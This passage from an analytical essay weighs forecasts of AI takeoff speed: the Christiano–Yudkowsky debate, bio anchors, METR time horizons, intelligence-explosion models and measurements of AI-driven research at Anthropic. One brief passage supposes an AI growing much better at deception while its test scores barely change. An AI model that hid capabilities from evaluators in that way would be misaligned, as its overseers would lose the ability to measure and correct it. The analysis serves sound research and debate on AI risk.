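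However, the argument depends on how fast AI's contribution grows, not only on whether it grows smoothly. If the contribution grew 1,000-fold a year, the curve would be just as smooth, but the total pace would be 1.001 one year before the crossover, 2 at the crossover and 1,001 one year after it. The pace would resemble the pace at the crossover only in the last few weeks before it. Christiano granted this. He said that if AI's ability to improve AI developed as AlphaZero's ability at Go did, "it would happen extremely fast". He doubts that it will, because he thinks big jumps become much rarer as a technology becomes more important and attracts more investment.

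He had worked out how far AlphaZero departed from the trend. Go programs had been gaining about 200 Elo points a year (Elo is a rating based on who beats whom), and DeepMind put AlphaZero about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012:

3,200 ÷ 200 = 16 years of progress in 5 years, or 11 years ahead

Some of the lead came from extra hardware, and ratings based on a program's games against itself tend to be too high. Christiano's best guess was still that the lead amounted to about ten years, which is enough to count as a jump by AI Impacts' standard. He explained it by saying that hardly anyone had invested in Go before.

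The crossover argument also assumes that human and AI contributions can be added together on one scale. Yudkowsky wouldn't accept such a scale. He asked how Christiano would measure the progress from GPT-2 to GPT-3, and whether the measure would capture the change in kind that many people felt. He also thinks a nearly complete ability can be worth almost nothing, like a self-driving car that handles 99% of road situations. An AI that could do 99% of AI research might make no progress alone, then make a great deal once it could do the last 1%.

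But people could supply the missing 1% in the meantime, and the mixed team would speed up well before the AI could work alone. Yudkowsky's objection is stronger against the measure Christiano chose, progress without human help, than against his conclusion. His refusal also weakens his own case, because without any measure of AI's contribution, nobody can predict when it will jump or show that it rises smoothly.

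### The biological anchors forecast

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast, written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, combined both methods. According to Cold Takes' *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Cotra asked when somebody would be able to afford to train a model the size of a human brain to do people's hardest tasks, given what training usually costs. She estimated the compute required from several biological "anchors", such as the computation a brain performs. She then extended the trends in spending, chip prices and algorithmic efficiency until the available compute met that requirement, which happened in the early 2050s. The forecast extrapolated these trends, but it also relied on the causal claim that enough compute would produce AGI.

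Yudkowsky attacked the forecast in 2021. He argued that the amount of computation a brain uses is weak evidence of how much an AI needs, because the two use it differently. He also expected new paradigms, which a steady rate of algorithmic progress can't represent. *Bio Anchors*, a wiki summary, includes his test of the model against the past. If algorithms had become about 50 times as efficient since the years before deep learning, then with 50 times the compute, the old techniques should have been able to do anything deep learning did in 2021. He thought this was plainly false. Gundlach's later finding that the transformer's advantage grows with scale supports him, because it means that no fixed multiple of compute would let old methods match new ones at every scale.

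Scott Alexander checked the inputs in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). He drew on a report card that John Crox had written in 2025 for a later version of the model by Tom Davidson, which added AI's effect on AI research. The trends in spending and chip prices held up well. The efficiency of algorithms did not:

| Yearly growth | Cotra and Davidson | Epoch AI's later estimate |
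|---|---|---|
| Compute used in training | 2.8-fold | 3.6-fold |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3-fold | 3.0-fold |
| Both together | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold |

Alexander describes the distance to AGI in the model as about twelve orders of magnitude. Covering it takes 22 years at 3.6-fold growth a year and 12 years at 10.7-fold. Correcting only the efficiency figure gives 13 years, so this input accounts for most of the error. The real models are more complicated, but Crox found a similar shift in Davidson's version, where using Epoch's numbers moved the expected date from 2043 to 2030.

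Cotra had warned that she had spent the least time on this input. Her main source, a study of image recognition, found that the compute needed to match AlexNet halved every 16 months. She slowed this to the equivalent of a halving every 32 months, reasoning that researchers could work directly on a narrow benchmark but not yet on an AI that transforms the world. The later estimate of 3.0-fold a year means a halving every 7.6 months, so the extrapolation was already too slow and her causal reasoning increased the error.

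The model also gave less than a 10% chance of AGI arriving as early as forecasters now expect. The AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn had criticised it for using single numbers instead of ranges for important growth rates. With a range of 1.3- to 3-fold for algorithmic progress, it would have given early dates a much higher probability.

### Who was right about the anchors

Alexander concludes that Cotra has mostly been right to expect smooth, measurable progress and that the new paradigm Yudkowsky expected hasn't appeared. But he also credits Yudkowsky with expecting AGI earlier than Cotra did, because Yudkowsky thought either deep learning would succeed quickly or somebody would find something better first.

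A reply, *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, gives Yudkowsky more credit. It counts test-time compute, which lets a model reason for longer before it answers, as the kind of change he meant. GPT-5 took only about 2.5 times as much training compute as GPT-4, whereas training compute had grown about 100-fold between earlier generations, so much of the improvement came from something other than larger training runs. One reader objected that extra reasoning soon costs more than hiring a person, so it can't replace growth in training for long.

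The reply also criticizes the averaging of anchors. Rough estimates often work because independent errors partly cancel. Multiplying five inputs that are each off by a factor of two typically gives a result off by less than a factor of five. But this fails if the method behind the guesses is unsound. One of Cotra's anchors added up the computation in all animal brains throughout evolution, and over 90% of it came from nematode worms. Alexander points out that removing the extreme anchors barely changes the forecast. The reply compares the forecast to that of an economist whose sensible central estimate lies between the return of Christ and the arrival of aliens, and says that the extremes are a reason to distrust the middle as well.

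David Schneider-Joseph's criticism, which Alexander relayed in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*, is more damaging because it concerns the middle directly. Cotra estimated that the algorithms of 2020 were about 300 times worse than the brain, partly by comparing dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Most of these comparisons would have given much the same figure 20 years earlier or later. Even at Cotra's slow rate, algorithms improve 190-fold in 20 years, so these comparisons can't measure how good algorithms are at a given time.

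The final score also depends on an event that hasn't happened, so Alexander judges Cotra's date against what forecasters now expect. He judges her efficiency figure against an estimate that is itself uncertain, as Anson Ho's wide range for algorithmic progress suggests.

### METR's time horizons

The best-known recent extrapolation, by METR, is based on task length rather than the brain. METR measures how long skilled people take to complete each task in a set, mostly in software, and fits a curve relating this time to a model's chance of success. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success. A two-hour horizon therefore measures task difficulty in human working time, and the AI may finish such a task in minutes.

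In March 2025, METR reported that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), published in January with a larger set of tasks, found faster growth in recent years. It put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, at 320 minutes. Extending each version of the trend from there to a month of full-time work, or about 160 hours, gives very different dates:

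| Trend since | Doubling time | Growth per year | 160 hours reached in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold | July 2028 |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold | August 2027 |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | February 2027 |

The measured doubling time also depends on the choice of tasks. For models since 2023, it was 165 days with the older set and 131 with the newer one. The measurement is weakest for long tasks, because METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the times for the rest. The 95% interval for Opus 4.5's time horizon ran from 170 to 729 minutes. Growth from the lower figure to the higher would take about nine months at the middle growth rate.

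METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* described the enlarged set as "nearly saturated". On 8 May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* found no later update as of 6 October. The series therefore has no reliable points for the period when the three forecasts would have diverged most clearly.

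METR also warns against reading the horizon as a measure of all work. Its tasks are self-contained and a computer can score them, while most jobs involve other people and unclear goals. Models did worse on messier tasks. The people METR timed were new to each problem, so they were slower than an employee who already knows the code. Horizons in other fields also appeared to grow exponentially, but from different starting levels.

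*Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* found a slower trend than METR's when models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. The best could handle questions that take people about three minutes, and this horizon has doubled roughly once a year since 2019. The two sets of tasks differ, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that written reasoning produced much of the faster growth in METR's results.

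Knowing what caused the faster growth since 2024 would help to choose between the rows of the table. As a commenter on *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* notes, developers began scaling up reinforcement learning for LLMs from almost nothing, so at first they could multiply it tenfold without making the whole training run much more expensive. If this caused the faster growth, growth should slow once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of each run, because it can't then grow much faster than the run as a whole. The 2024 trend would then be a poor guide to 2028. The faster growth could also be measurement noise. *METR Time Horizons* observes that the 50% horizon has recently grown faster than the 80% horizon, although the two used to grow together.

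### When to trust each method

An extrapolation can be trusted as long as the causes of the trend keep operating. Cotra's forecasts of spending and chip prices did well because companies kept investing for much the same reasons as before. The Go trend failed because it came from a field that had little money until DeepMind entered it. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten defends extending AI trends by citing the long runs of Moore's law, American economic output and solar panels. Those are good precedents for trends with stable causes, but people remember them partly because they lasted.

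A causal account needs to have made correct predictions that would probably have failed if the account were wrong. Fermi made such a prediction during his reactor experiment in December 1942, when he had an assistant withdraw a control rod in steps. After each of the earlier steps, the neutron level rose and then levelled off, so anyone extrapolating would have expected the same after the last one. Before that step, Fermi announced that this time the level would keep climbing. It doubled every two minutes until he stopped the reaction 28 minutes later, by which time it had grown about 16,000-fold.

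Nobody has a theory of intelligence with a record like that. Yudkowsky's forecast that AGI would come before the 2050s looks good so far, but he allowed for two routes to it, so early arrival through deep learning would be little evidence for his views on paradigms. In 2021, Christiano told Yudkowsky he wished the theory would produce some prediction, before the end of the world, about how AI would look different. A reader of the reply to Alexander defended Yudkowsky with the story of an engineer who charges $5 for making a chalk mark on a broken machine and $495 for knowing where to put it. Expert judgement can be that valuable, but others can confirm it only after they see the outcome.

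The start of takeoff is hard to predict with either method. Past trends came from the work of human researchers, so they become a less reliable guide as AI takes over more of the research. The causal accounts meant to replace them have produced few predictions about AI-run research that anyone has been able to check. Researchers could test each account by comparing its predictions with the actual pace while AI supplies a tenth or a quarter of the progress, provided that this early stage lasts long enough.

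## What quantitative models of AI research can and cannot decide

Forecasters who want to know how fast research will go once AI does most of it usually start from an equation that economists use for technological growth:

dS/dt = S^(1−β) × R^λ

*S* is the level of software, such as the performance developers get from a given amount of compute, and dS/dt is the speed at which it rises. *R* is research effort. The exponent λ captures the returns to more effort. At λ = 1, twice the effort gives twice the speed, while a lower value means that extra researchers partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent β captures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by *S* gives the percentage growth rate:

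growth rate = R^λ ÷ S^β

If both exponents are 1, software that is twice as good needs twice the research effort to keep improving at the same percentage rate. Human teams can supply that extra effort for a while by hiring. If AI does the research, better software also increases the research effort, because the same chips can run more AI researchers or better ones. The simplest assumption is that *R* rises in proportion to *S*. Progress then accelerates if r = λ ÷ β is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1.

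With β = 1, each doubling of software takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. That is about 0.87 times as long at r = 1.2 and 1.15 times as long at r = 0.8. The small difference soon adds up. Suppose that the first doubling takes six months:

| r | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.15 times as long | 10.1 years |
| 1 | the same | 5 years |
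| 1.2 | 0.87 times as long | 2.9 years |
| 1.5 | 0.71 times as long | 1.7 years |
| 2 | half as long | 1 year |

At r = 1.2, the equation gives infinitely many doublings in less than four years, so anyone who uses it this way has to add a separate limit.

When growth is steady, r is the number of times software doubles for each doubling of research effort, so past growth gives a rough estimate of it. Epoch AI estimates that efficiency grows 3-fold, or 1.58 doublings, a year. If research effort grew 2.5-fold a year over the same period, r is 1.2, but if it grew 4-fold, r is 0.8. Nobody has a precise measure of research effort, which includes experiments as well as people. The efficiency figure is no more certain. Anson Ho's range for it, from 2-fold to 50-fold a year, would put r between 0.8 and 4.3 even if research effort were known to have grown 2.5-fold a year. Some of the past gain also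 came from improvements that grow with scale, and AIs working on a fixed supply of chips would not get that part.

### From Davidson's model to Forethought's

Tom Davidson built an influential model of this kind for Open Philanthropy in 2023. In his "compute-centric" framework, AI can do a larger share of people's mental work as training compute grows and algorithms improve, and this automation speeds up research on software and chips. His best guess was that training an AI to do all of this work would take 10³⁶ FLOPs with 2020 algorithms, and that a ten-thousandth of that would be enough for 20% of the work, measured by economic value. He thought going from 20% to 100% would most likely take about three years, with roughly a 25% chance of taking less than one.

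Much of that answer depends on the 10,000-fold gap. Epoch AI later estimated that compute and efficiency together grow 10.7-fold a year. At that rate, crossing the gap takes 3.9 years without any help from AI, while crossing a tenfold gap takes about one year. Davidson had to set the gap largely by judgement. Someone who thinks half a core of intelligence is nearly worthless would choose a very narrow gap and get a very fast takeoff from the same equations.

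*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, a Forethought paper by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, separates the feedback loop in software from two slower ones, one in which AI designs better chips and another in which it helps to build more of them. Only the software loop can run without new factories, so it is the one that could produce a takeoff within months.

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) models this feedback loop from the point where AI can do all AI research. Its three main inputs are how much faster software improves at the start (2 to 32 times), the value of r (0.4 to 3.6, falling as software approaches its limits), and how far away those limits are. Thousands of runs with different values give about a 60% chance that more than three years of progress at the recent pace happen in under a year, and about a 20% chance that more than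 ten years of progress do.

If every doubling within the range for r is equally likely, the chance that r exceeds 1 is 58%, so the most basic question, whether progress speeds up at all, is close to a coin toss. The third input is even less certain. One of the paper's authors explained in the comments that he had interviewed people about how far software might improve beyond the brain's efficiency, then had others review the results. He agreed with a critic that the true uncertainty is far wider than the model's range, and that a wider range would make really dramatic outcomes more likely.

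### Whether thinking can replace experiments

A researcher who thinks 100 times as fast still has to wait for a two-week training run to finish. This is the compute-bottleneck objection: AI could supply almost unlimited thinking, but the number of chips limits how many ideas anyone can test. Economists describe such a limit with a formula that combines two inputs. In the version with equal weights, *L* is labour, *K* is compute for experiments, and ρ measures how well one can replace the other:

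R = (½L^ρ + ½K^ρ)^(1/ρ)

As ρ approaches 0, this becomes the square root of *L* × *K*, and more thinking always helps. When ρ is negative, research effort has a ceiling that no amount of thinking can raise. If compute stays fixed and labour grows, research effort rises by these factors:

| ρ | 12 times the labour | 100 times | A million times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.5 | 10 | 1,000 | none |
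| −0.2 | 3.0 | 6.0 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.5 | 2.4 | 3.3 | 4.0 | 4 |
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

Someone who chooses −0.5 can rule out an explosion before looking at r. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure the right value in 2025, using data on four AI companies from 2014 to 2024. The data were compatible with opposite answers. Labour and compute could easily replace each other in their main version, but not in a second version that accounted for the growing size of the leading models.

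Davidson replies to the objection by questioning the ceilings it puts on the speed of progress. At ρ = −0.5, a company with infinitely many brilliant researchers, all thinking infinitely fast, would make progress only four times as fast as before. He finds that hard to believe, since such researchers could choose better experiments, stop failing ones early and learn more from each result. Better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs, so a fixed set of chips can run more of them.

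The last point makes a large difference even at ρ = 0. Suppose that r would be 1.2 if labour and experiments both grew in proportion to software:

- If the number of experiments stays fixed, only labour grows, and the effective r is 0.6.
- If experiments grow half as fast as software on a logarithmic scale, it is 0.9.
- If they grow as fast as software, it is 1.2 again.

Critics can answer that the experiments that matter use models close in size to the best current ones. The compute these experiments need doesn't fall, because developers use each gain in efficiency to make the best models better. Some ideas also show their value only in very large training runs, and nobody knows what share of future progress will depend on such ideas.

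### Measurements from inside Anthropic

Until 2026, most inputs to these models came from public data about past research. That September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed regular measurements from inside AI companies, including the share of research that AI does. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February.

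According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model graded it on a six-level scale that Epoch AI had proposed. "Leading" is the second-highest level, where AI does most of a task from a general instruction and people supervise. Claude did none of the measured work fully on its own, but it was at least a collaborator on more than 90% of it.

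The rise from 1% to 26% in six months looks abrupt, but the grading exaggerates it. A task counts in full once it passes from "collaborating" to "leading", so modest improvements on many tasks near the border can produce a steep rise. The share also doesn't determine how fast research goes. If Claude did its 26% instantly and everything else took as long as before, the work would go only 1.35 times as fast:

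1 ÷ (1 − 0.26) ≈ 1.35

The true figure could be higher, because Claude also speeds up work that it doesn't lead, or lower, because people have to check its work. The formula gives a tenfold speedup for a share of 90% and a hundredfold speedup for 99%, so the last few tasks add far more to the speedup than the first few.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates the speedup more directly. METR's staff spent over eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed employees and examined internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but wouldn't have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that growth on Anthropic's capability index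 was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the scores gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio was 1.4.

These models require an estimate of how much of the acceleration AI caused. METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. Other causes are possible, since Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had already found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures in April and attributed it to reasoning models. A new training method can speed up progress without AI contributing to AI research. METR's reasons for its estimate might settle the question, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR adds that much of this evidence has several plausible interpretations.

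Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked backwards from METR's result to how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working. Cotra is now at METR but didn't take part in the assessment. Capability depends on training compute as well as software, so software has to more than double its pace for the total to double. If compute supplied half of earlier progress, for example, software must now improve three times as fast:

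½ + (½ × 3) = 2

Because it is uncertain how much of the credit belongs to AI, she uses a factor of two to three. She then assumes that labour and experiments matter about equally and that ρ is 0. Research effort then grows as the square root of labour, so labour must be 4 to 9 times as productive. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so she estimates that labour would by now need to be perhaps ten times as productive. Anthropic's staff informally reported a factor of about 12.

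That agreement is encouraging but not very strong. Programmers in a 2025 METR experiment believed that AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. Even if 12 is exactly right, we can infer little about the bottleneck from it. With 12 times the labour, the four values of ρ in the table give software progress between 1.8 and 3.5 times as fast, and all four results fit within METR's uncertainty. The measurements were therefore made too early to distinguish between these values, even though the ceilings they imply range from 2 to infinity.

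Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reached a similar conclusion in *When AI Builds AI*. It says that researchers may find it hard to detect an extreme intelligence explosion in advance or to rule one out, and that nearly all the relevant evidence comes from patchy, voluntary releases by companies.

### The AI Futures Project's forecasts

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, has repeatedly revised its forecasts, and the revisions show how much the forecasts depend on their inputs. Its model first predicts when a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. It then simulates how automated coding and better "research taste" (skill at choosing experiments) speed up the rest of AI research.

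The original version, from December 2025, used METR's time horizons to set how capable an AI must be to fully automate coding. Eli Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, called this method serviceable but hugely weak. Nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to a fully automated coder, or whether any finite one does. In August they added a method based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's engineers. An uplift of 1 means no speedup, so they extrapolate the amount above 1.

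The forecasts moved earlier during 2026, although progress had at first been slower than in *AI 2027*. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measured progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, an estimate they later raised to 75%. By April, Kokotajlo had moved his median date for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). In August, he gave even odds that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029. This term means an AI that a company would rather rely on alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI.

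METR's report caused the largest revision. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took it to imply that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast, which matches 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8 ≈ 1.7). Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, had given under 4% to a speedup that large by November. All of them now expect the superhuman researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They tried several methods:

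| Method | Superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Full model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speedup in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Extending recent gains in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the speedup per point on the Epoch index | July or December 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's automation levels | late 2027 |
| Extending staff reports of their own speedup | mid-2028 |

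The five dates are close together, but they aren't independent, because all the methods rely on data from METR or Anthropic. If the speedup is nearer the bottom of METR's range, most of the dates are too early. If the total speedup were 1.3, AI's part would be only about 1.2, which would have surprised few people.

The full model's date moved later when Lifland and colleagues also required a speedup of 1.2 in May. If the speedup rose from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months, and the amount above 1 keeps multiplying by 3.5 every six months, progress will be about 9.6 times as fast in November 2027. If the May speedup was 1.4 instead, the multiplier is 1.75 and progress will be only about 3.1 times as fast. Outsiders can't tell from the published data whether the May speedup was 1.2 or 1.4.

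### Writing in a jump

These models give takeoff lengths that differ by years, but progress is smooth in all of them. *S* passes through every value on its way up, and research effort rises with it. If r is high enough, ten years of progress can happen in one, which might well count as a jump relative to the old trend. But each system would still be only slightly better than the one before, as Christiano expects. However many times such a model is run, its smooth curves are not evidence against Yudkowsky, because the modeller assumed smoothness at the start.

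A modeller can easily write in a jump. Suppose software has a 3% chance each year of an immediate 100-fold leap. The chance of at least one leap in five years is then:

1 − 0.97⁵ ≈ 14%

This is the original assumption in another form. It tells nobody whether 3% was right.

The same limit affects what Lifland and colleagues could learn from November's surprise. They kept only the simulated histories that matched METR's estimate, but every history they started with was smooth, so they could find only smooth explanations. If Anthropic had found one unusually large idea, its effect would have appeared in the matching runs as rapid self-improvement. Those runs would then predict further acceleration, even though growth might return to its earlier rate once the company had used up the idea. METR attributes most of the speedup to AI, which makes this less likely, but the model couldn't have revealed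 the mistake.

To represent Byrnes's view, a model would need to include at least two technologies, LLMs and a new paradigm that starts far behind and improves at its own rate. The capability people see is that of whichever technology is ahead. Suppose that LLMs double in capability every year and the new paradigm starts at a thousandth of their level. If it doubles every week, it catches up in about ten weeks, and until then the best available AI improves only at the usual LLM rate. Ten weeks later the new paradigm is about 1,000 times ahead, a gain that LLMs would have needed ten years to make. Someone tracking only the best available AI would see a sudden jump, even though each technology improved smoothly.

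Now suppose that the new paradigm doubles every six months. It takes ten years to catch up, and from then on the best AI improves twice as fast as before. Anyone who follows the new method has a decade of warning before the acceleration. This scenario is closer to what Greenblatt expects, so the two men could use the same model and disagree only about the new paradigm's doubling time.

A model of Yudkowsky's view would also need a rule for converting software into ability, in which ability can rise very steeply around the point where a missing piece is added. It would have to represent several abilities separately, so that an AI could become much better at research or deception while its test scores barely changed. Unless its author said beforehand where the steep part lies and what people should observe just before it, the model could fit almost any history and would be as hard to test as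 a smooth curve with a free choice of r.

Modellers might be able to use records of past research to estimate how often new paradigms appear and how quickly they overtake their predecessors. Small experiments might also detect a rival to LLMs while it is still weak. But data on LLMs can't show how fast an undiscovered technology will improve, which is what Byrnes and Greenblatt disagree about most.

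## Why shared evidence has not settled the dispute

In September 2021, Christiano told Yudkowsky that he was willing to bet on almost anything, preferably AI. Over several conversations they discussed products, world output, mathematics and translation without agreeing on a bet, although they later made one about a mathematics olympiad. The reasons they struggled to agree on a bet also explain much of why later news about AI has changed so few minds.

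### Two forecasts with the same near future

Christiano first looked for a bet about sales. He argued that if an AI that ends the world could come out of nowhere, products worth $100 billion a year should sometimes come out of nowhere too. Yudkowsky didn't expect such products because he thought regulation would keep most of them off the market. He said the company that ends the world could use the same technology to build a true self-driving car, but the world would end a few years before regulators would have approved the car. Christiano concluded that this removed most of the easily checked differences between them, because sales had been the only general way to tell whether an advance was a big deal.

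They also tried to find a bet about Codex, OpenAI's new programming assistant. Christiano guessed that it would start at less than $10 million a year in revenue and then roughly double every year. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years, or if it improved sharply within two years and programmers everywhere adopted it. He might have bet on "literally anything else" against a specific forecast from Christiano, but they couldn't agree on how to measure jumps in revenue. Another possible bet was whether world output would grow by 10% in one year before any catastrophe, but Yudkowsky could win it only once the world had ended.

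The Riemann hypothesis looked more promising as a test. Christiano gave a one-in-three chance that an automated proof would come before world output grew by a sustained 7% a year, and he guessed that Yudkowsky would say over 90%. But Yudkowsky was mainly confident that the growth wouldn't come. He put the chance of the proof itself at about 40% if the world had around five years left and 65% if it had longer. The next day, Christiano said such a proof wouldn't surprise him much.

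Williams reported that in November 2026 Alpöge announced the proof he had found with Claude, and world growth is still far below 7%. By the two men's own figures, this favours Yudkowsky by between 1.2 to 1 (40% against 33%) and 2 to 1 (65% against 33%). Those ratios assume that a proof counts as automated even when a mathematician did much of the steering. The result is one of the most famous in mathematics, but it is weak evidence about takeoff because neither man's forecast had depended on it.

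### Whose trend it is

Ajeya Cotra suggested that Yudkowsky and Christiano choose a set of benchmarks, extrapolate the trend relating each score to model size, and bet on how many scores would rise above their trends within two or three years. Yudkowsky thought they would not agree on the odds. In the argument he imagined, he would point out that AI was taking less and less time to go from human level to superhuman level in one field after another. Christiano would call this a fine trend and bet that it would continue. Yudkowsky would object, "No that is MY trend, you don't get to follow it", because he thought Christiano's view implied that the time should stay constant. Christiano would answer that he was allowed to follow trends like anyone else.

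Suppose that 3 of the last 20 benchmarks broke upward from their trends. Sensible people on both sides would start from a 15% chance that the next one will too, whatever they think about the distant future, so they would have nothing to bet on. Yudkowsky suggested that finding a bet might be easier if he and his opponent couldn't see the graphs and knew only the values for 2010 and 2011, because they would then have to use their theories. In practice, both had already seen most of the data.

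Yudkowsky also expects people to keep popular benchmarks on trend by optimizing for the scores, while the scores become less accurate measures of what they were meant to track. Both men therefore expect smooth progress on these benchmarks. Yudkowsky thought people's own sense of how intelligent a system seems would be harder to fool, but much harder to bet on.

Another obstacle was that each man wanted the other to make the first risky prediction. Yudkowsky wanted Christiano to disagree with superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments. Christiano replied that if Yudkowsky thought trend-following was bad reasoning, he should be able to name a case where it would fail. I think Christiano had the stronger argument, since a method's critic should be able to say where it fails. Yudkowsky did expect trends in particular technologies to break down often, and trends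 across several technologies to break upwards occasionally, when somebody invents something as important as the transformer. But he didn't say which trends would break or when, so Christiano had nothing definite to bet against.

### The EfficientZero argument

On 3 November 2021, Yudkowsky brought up EfficientZero, a program that learned Atari video games from only about two hours of play each. He said the result, if true, looked like "straight-up falsifying" Christiano's view of modern AI. EfficientZero was based on DeepMind's MuZero, which had trained on 200 million frames of play. Yudkowsky quoted 100,000 frames for EfficientZero, which would be a 2,000-fold improvement, although MuZero had apparently reached higher scores.

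The estimated gain soon shrank. Rohin Shah noted that EfficientZero's average score was 2.7 times the previous best. Yudkowsky answered that a ratio of scores means little, and that they needed to know how much more play the older program would need to match EfficientZero. The writer Gwern Branwen estimated that it would need about four times as much. Christiano guessed that the previous two years had brought a fourfold gain and then a twofold one, and concluded that another fourfold gain was not extraordinary.

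He also argued that very few people were working in this field. Work on the benchmark had begun only about two years earlier, MuZero's designers hadn't aimed at learning from so little play, and a small academic group held the previous record. That group's program was better at predicting what would happen in a game, while MuZero was better at searching through possible moves. He thought that simply combining the two would have beaten the record. He estimated that this area of research was at least 1,000 times more neglected than anything close to transformative AI would be. He would have been more surprised by the new result if DeepMind had recently made a similar effort and failed. In that case, he might have given a new team only a 10–20% chance of a big improvement.

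Yudkowsky said that Christiano's view had to "defy or excuse" a result like EfficientZero. He argued that if a program could leap ahead because few people had worked on the problem for two years, the same could happen with the system that ends the world. Christiano agreed that his forecast depends on more people working on the path to transformative AI than worked on language models in 2021. Yudkowsky then pointed out that most of the smooth trends he had earlier offered as evidence for Christiano's view also came from unprofitable work, so if EfficientZero didn't count, they shouldn't count for much either. This is a fair demand, because Christiano's condition should apply equally to evidence for and against his view.

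But Yudkowsky's view was just as compatible with inconvenient results. Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run Open Philanthropy, asked why the argument hadn't paused once the gain turned out to be fourfold. Yudkowsky admitted that he had first imagined a tenfold to hundredfold gain, and agreed that fourfold in two years was normal for software. He added that even an innovation that looked like a 20% improvement could end the world if it made some necessary step possible for the first time. The small gain therefore didn't count against his larger theory, although a large one would have supported him.

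DeepMind published a similar result almost immediately. Beth Barnes, another AI safety researcher in the discussion, heard from a friend at DeepMind that the company had tried the main idea before it was interested in learning from little data, and had then ignored the idea for a while. Christiano counted three points in his favour: the gain was smaller than Yudkowsky had first thought, DeepMind had kept up with the outsiders, and the company had never cared much about this measure. Yudkowsky conceded what he called a "Bayes point", a small amount of evidence for Christiano.

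He also said he wasn't worried, because most weeks are quiet even if progress is jerky. Christiano will therefore win a little in most weeks, and Yudkowsky will win it back once every year or two. If each quiet week favours Christiano by 1.01 to 1, two years of them favour him by about 2.8 to 1. A single jump that favours Yudkowsky by 3 to 1 cancels this, so the answer depends heavily on whether someone stops counting a week before the jump or a week after.

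One reader thought the whole dispute depended on where people draw the boundary of a field. Before the Wright brothers, for example, few people were building heavier-than-air machines, but many had worked on flight if balloons and airships count. After any jump, a defender of continuity could say that the decisive technology had been its own small, neglected field. Christiano answered that the same argument applies to solar panels, rockets and everything else. If neglected fields often produced large jumps in things people care about, we should see those jumps in the history of such technologies. That is a good reply about how often jumps happen, but it gives no way to tell in advance which fields are crowded.

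Consciousness researchers have the same trouble. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, which comes from a joint test of rival theories, explains that a theory may need extra assumptions before it predicts anything about an experiment designed for another theory, which leaves its supporters with little confidence in the prediction. Looking for tests on which every theory makes a prediction can also lead researchers to test something peripheral. Atari games and the Riemann hypothesis were peripheral to both men's forecasts.

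### No agreed unit of progress

When Christiano asked whether they could at least compare AI in 2021 with AI in 2022 and talk about the rate of progress, Yudkowsky replied, "What would even be the Y-axis on that graph?" He felt that progress had been faster from 2015 to 2017 than from 2018 to 2020, but he couldn't say what had been faster. Christiano suggested measuring how quickly the compute needed for a given task falls, and how quickly results improve when spending stays the same. Yudkowsky thought the first measure would be nice to have but saw no obvious connection between it and anything important.

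Christiano and Yudkowsky came closest to a shared unit ten days after their first conversation. Christiano said he would be surprised if a clever idea did more good than spending four times as much on compute, and more surprised each year. Yudkowsky asked about the transformer. Christiano looked up the original results and found a gain of about 100-fold for English-to-German translation and about 10-fold for English-to-French. He was surprised and accepted this as evidence against his view, but said there were many other data points. He kept his prediction that gains this large would become rare.

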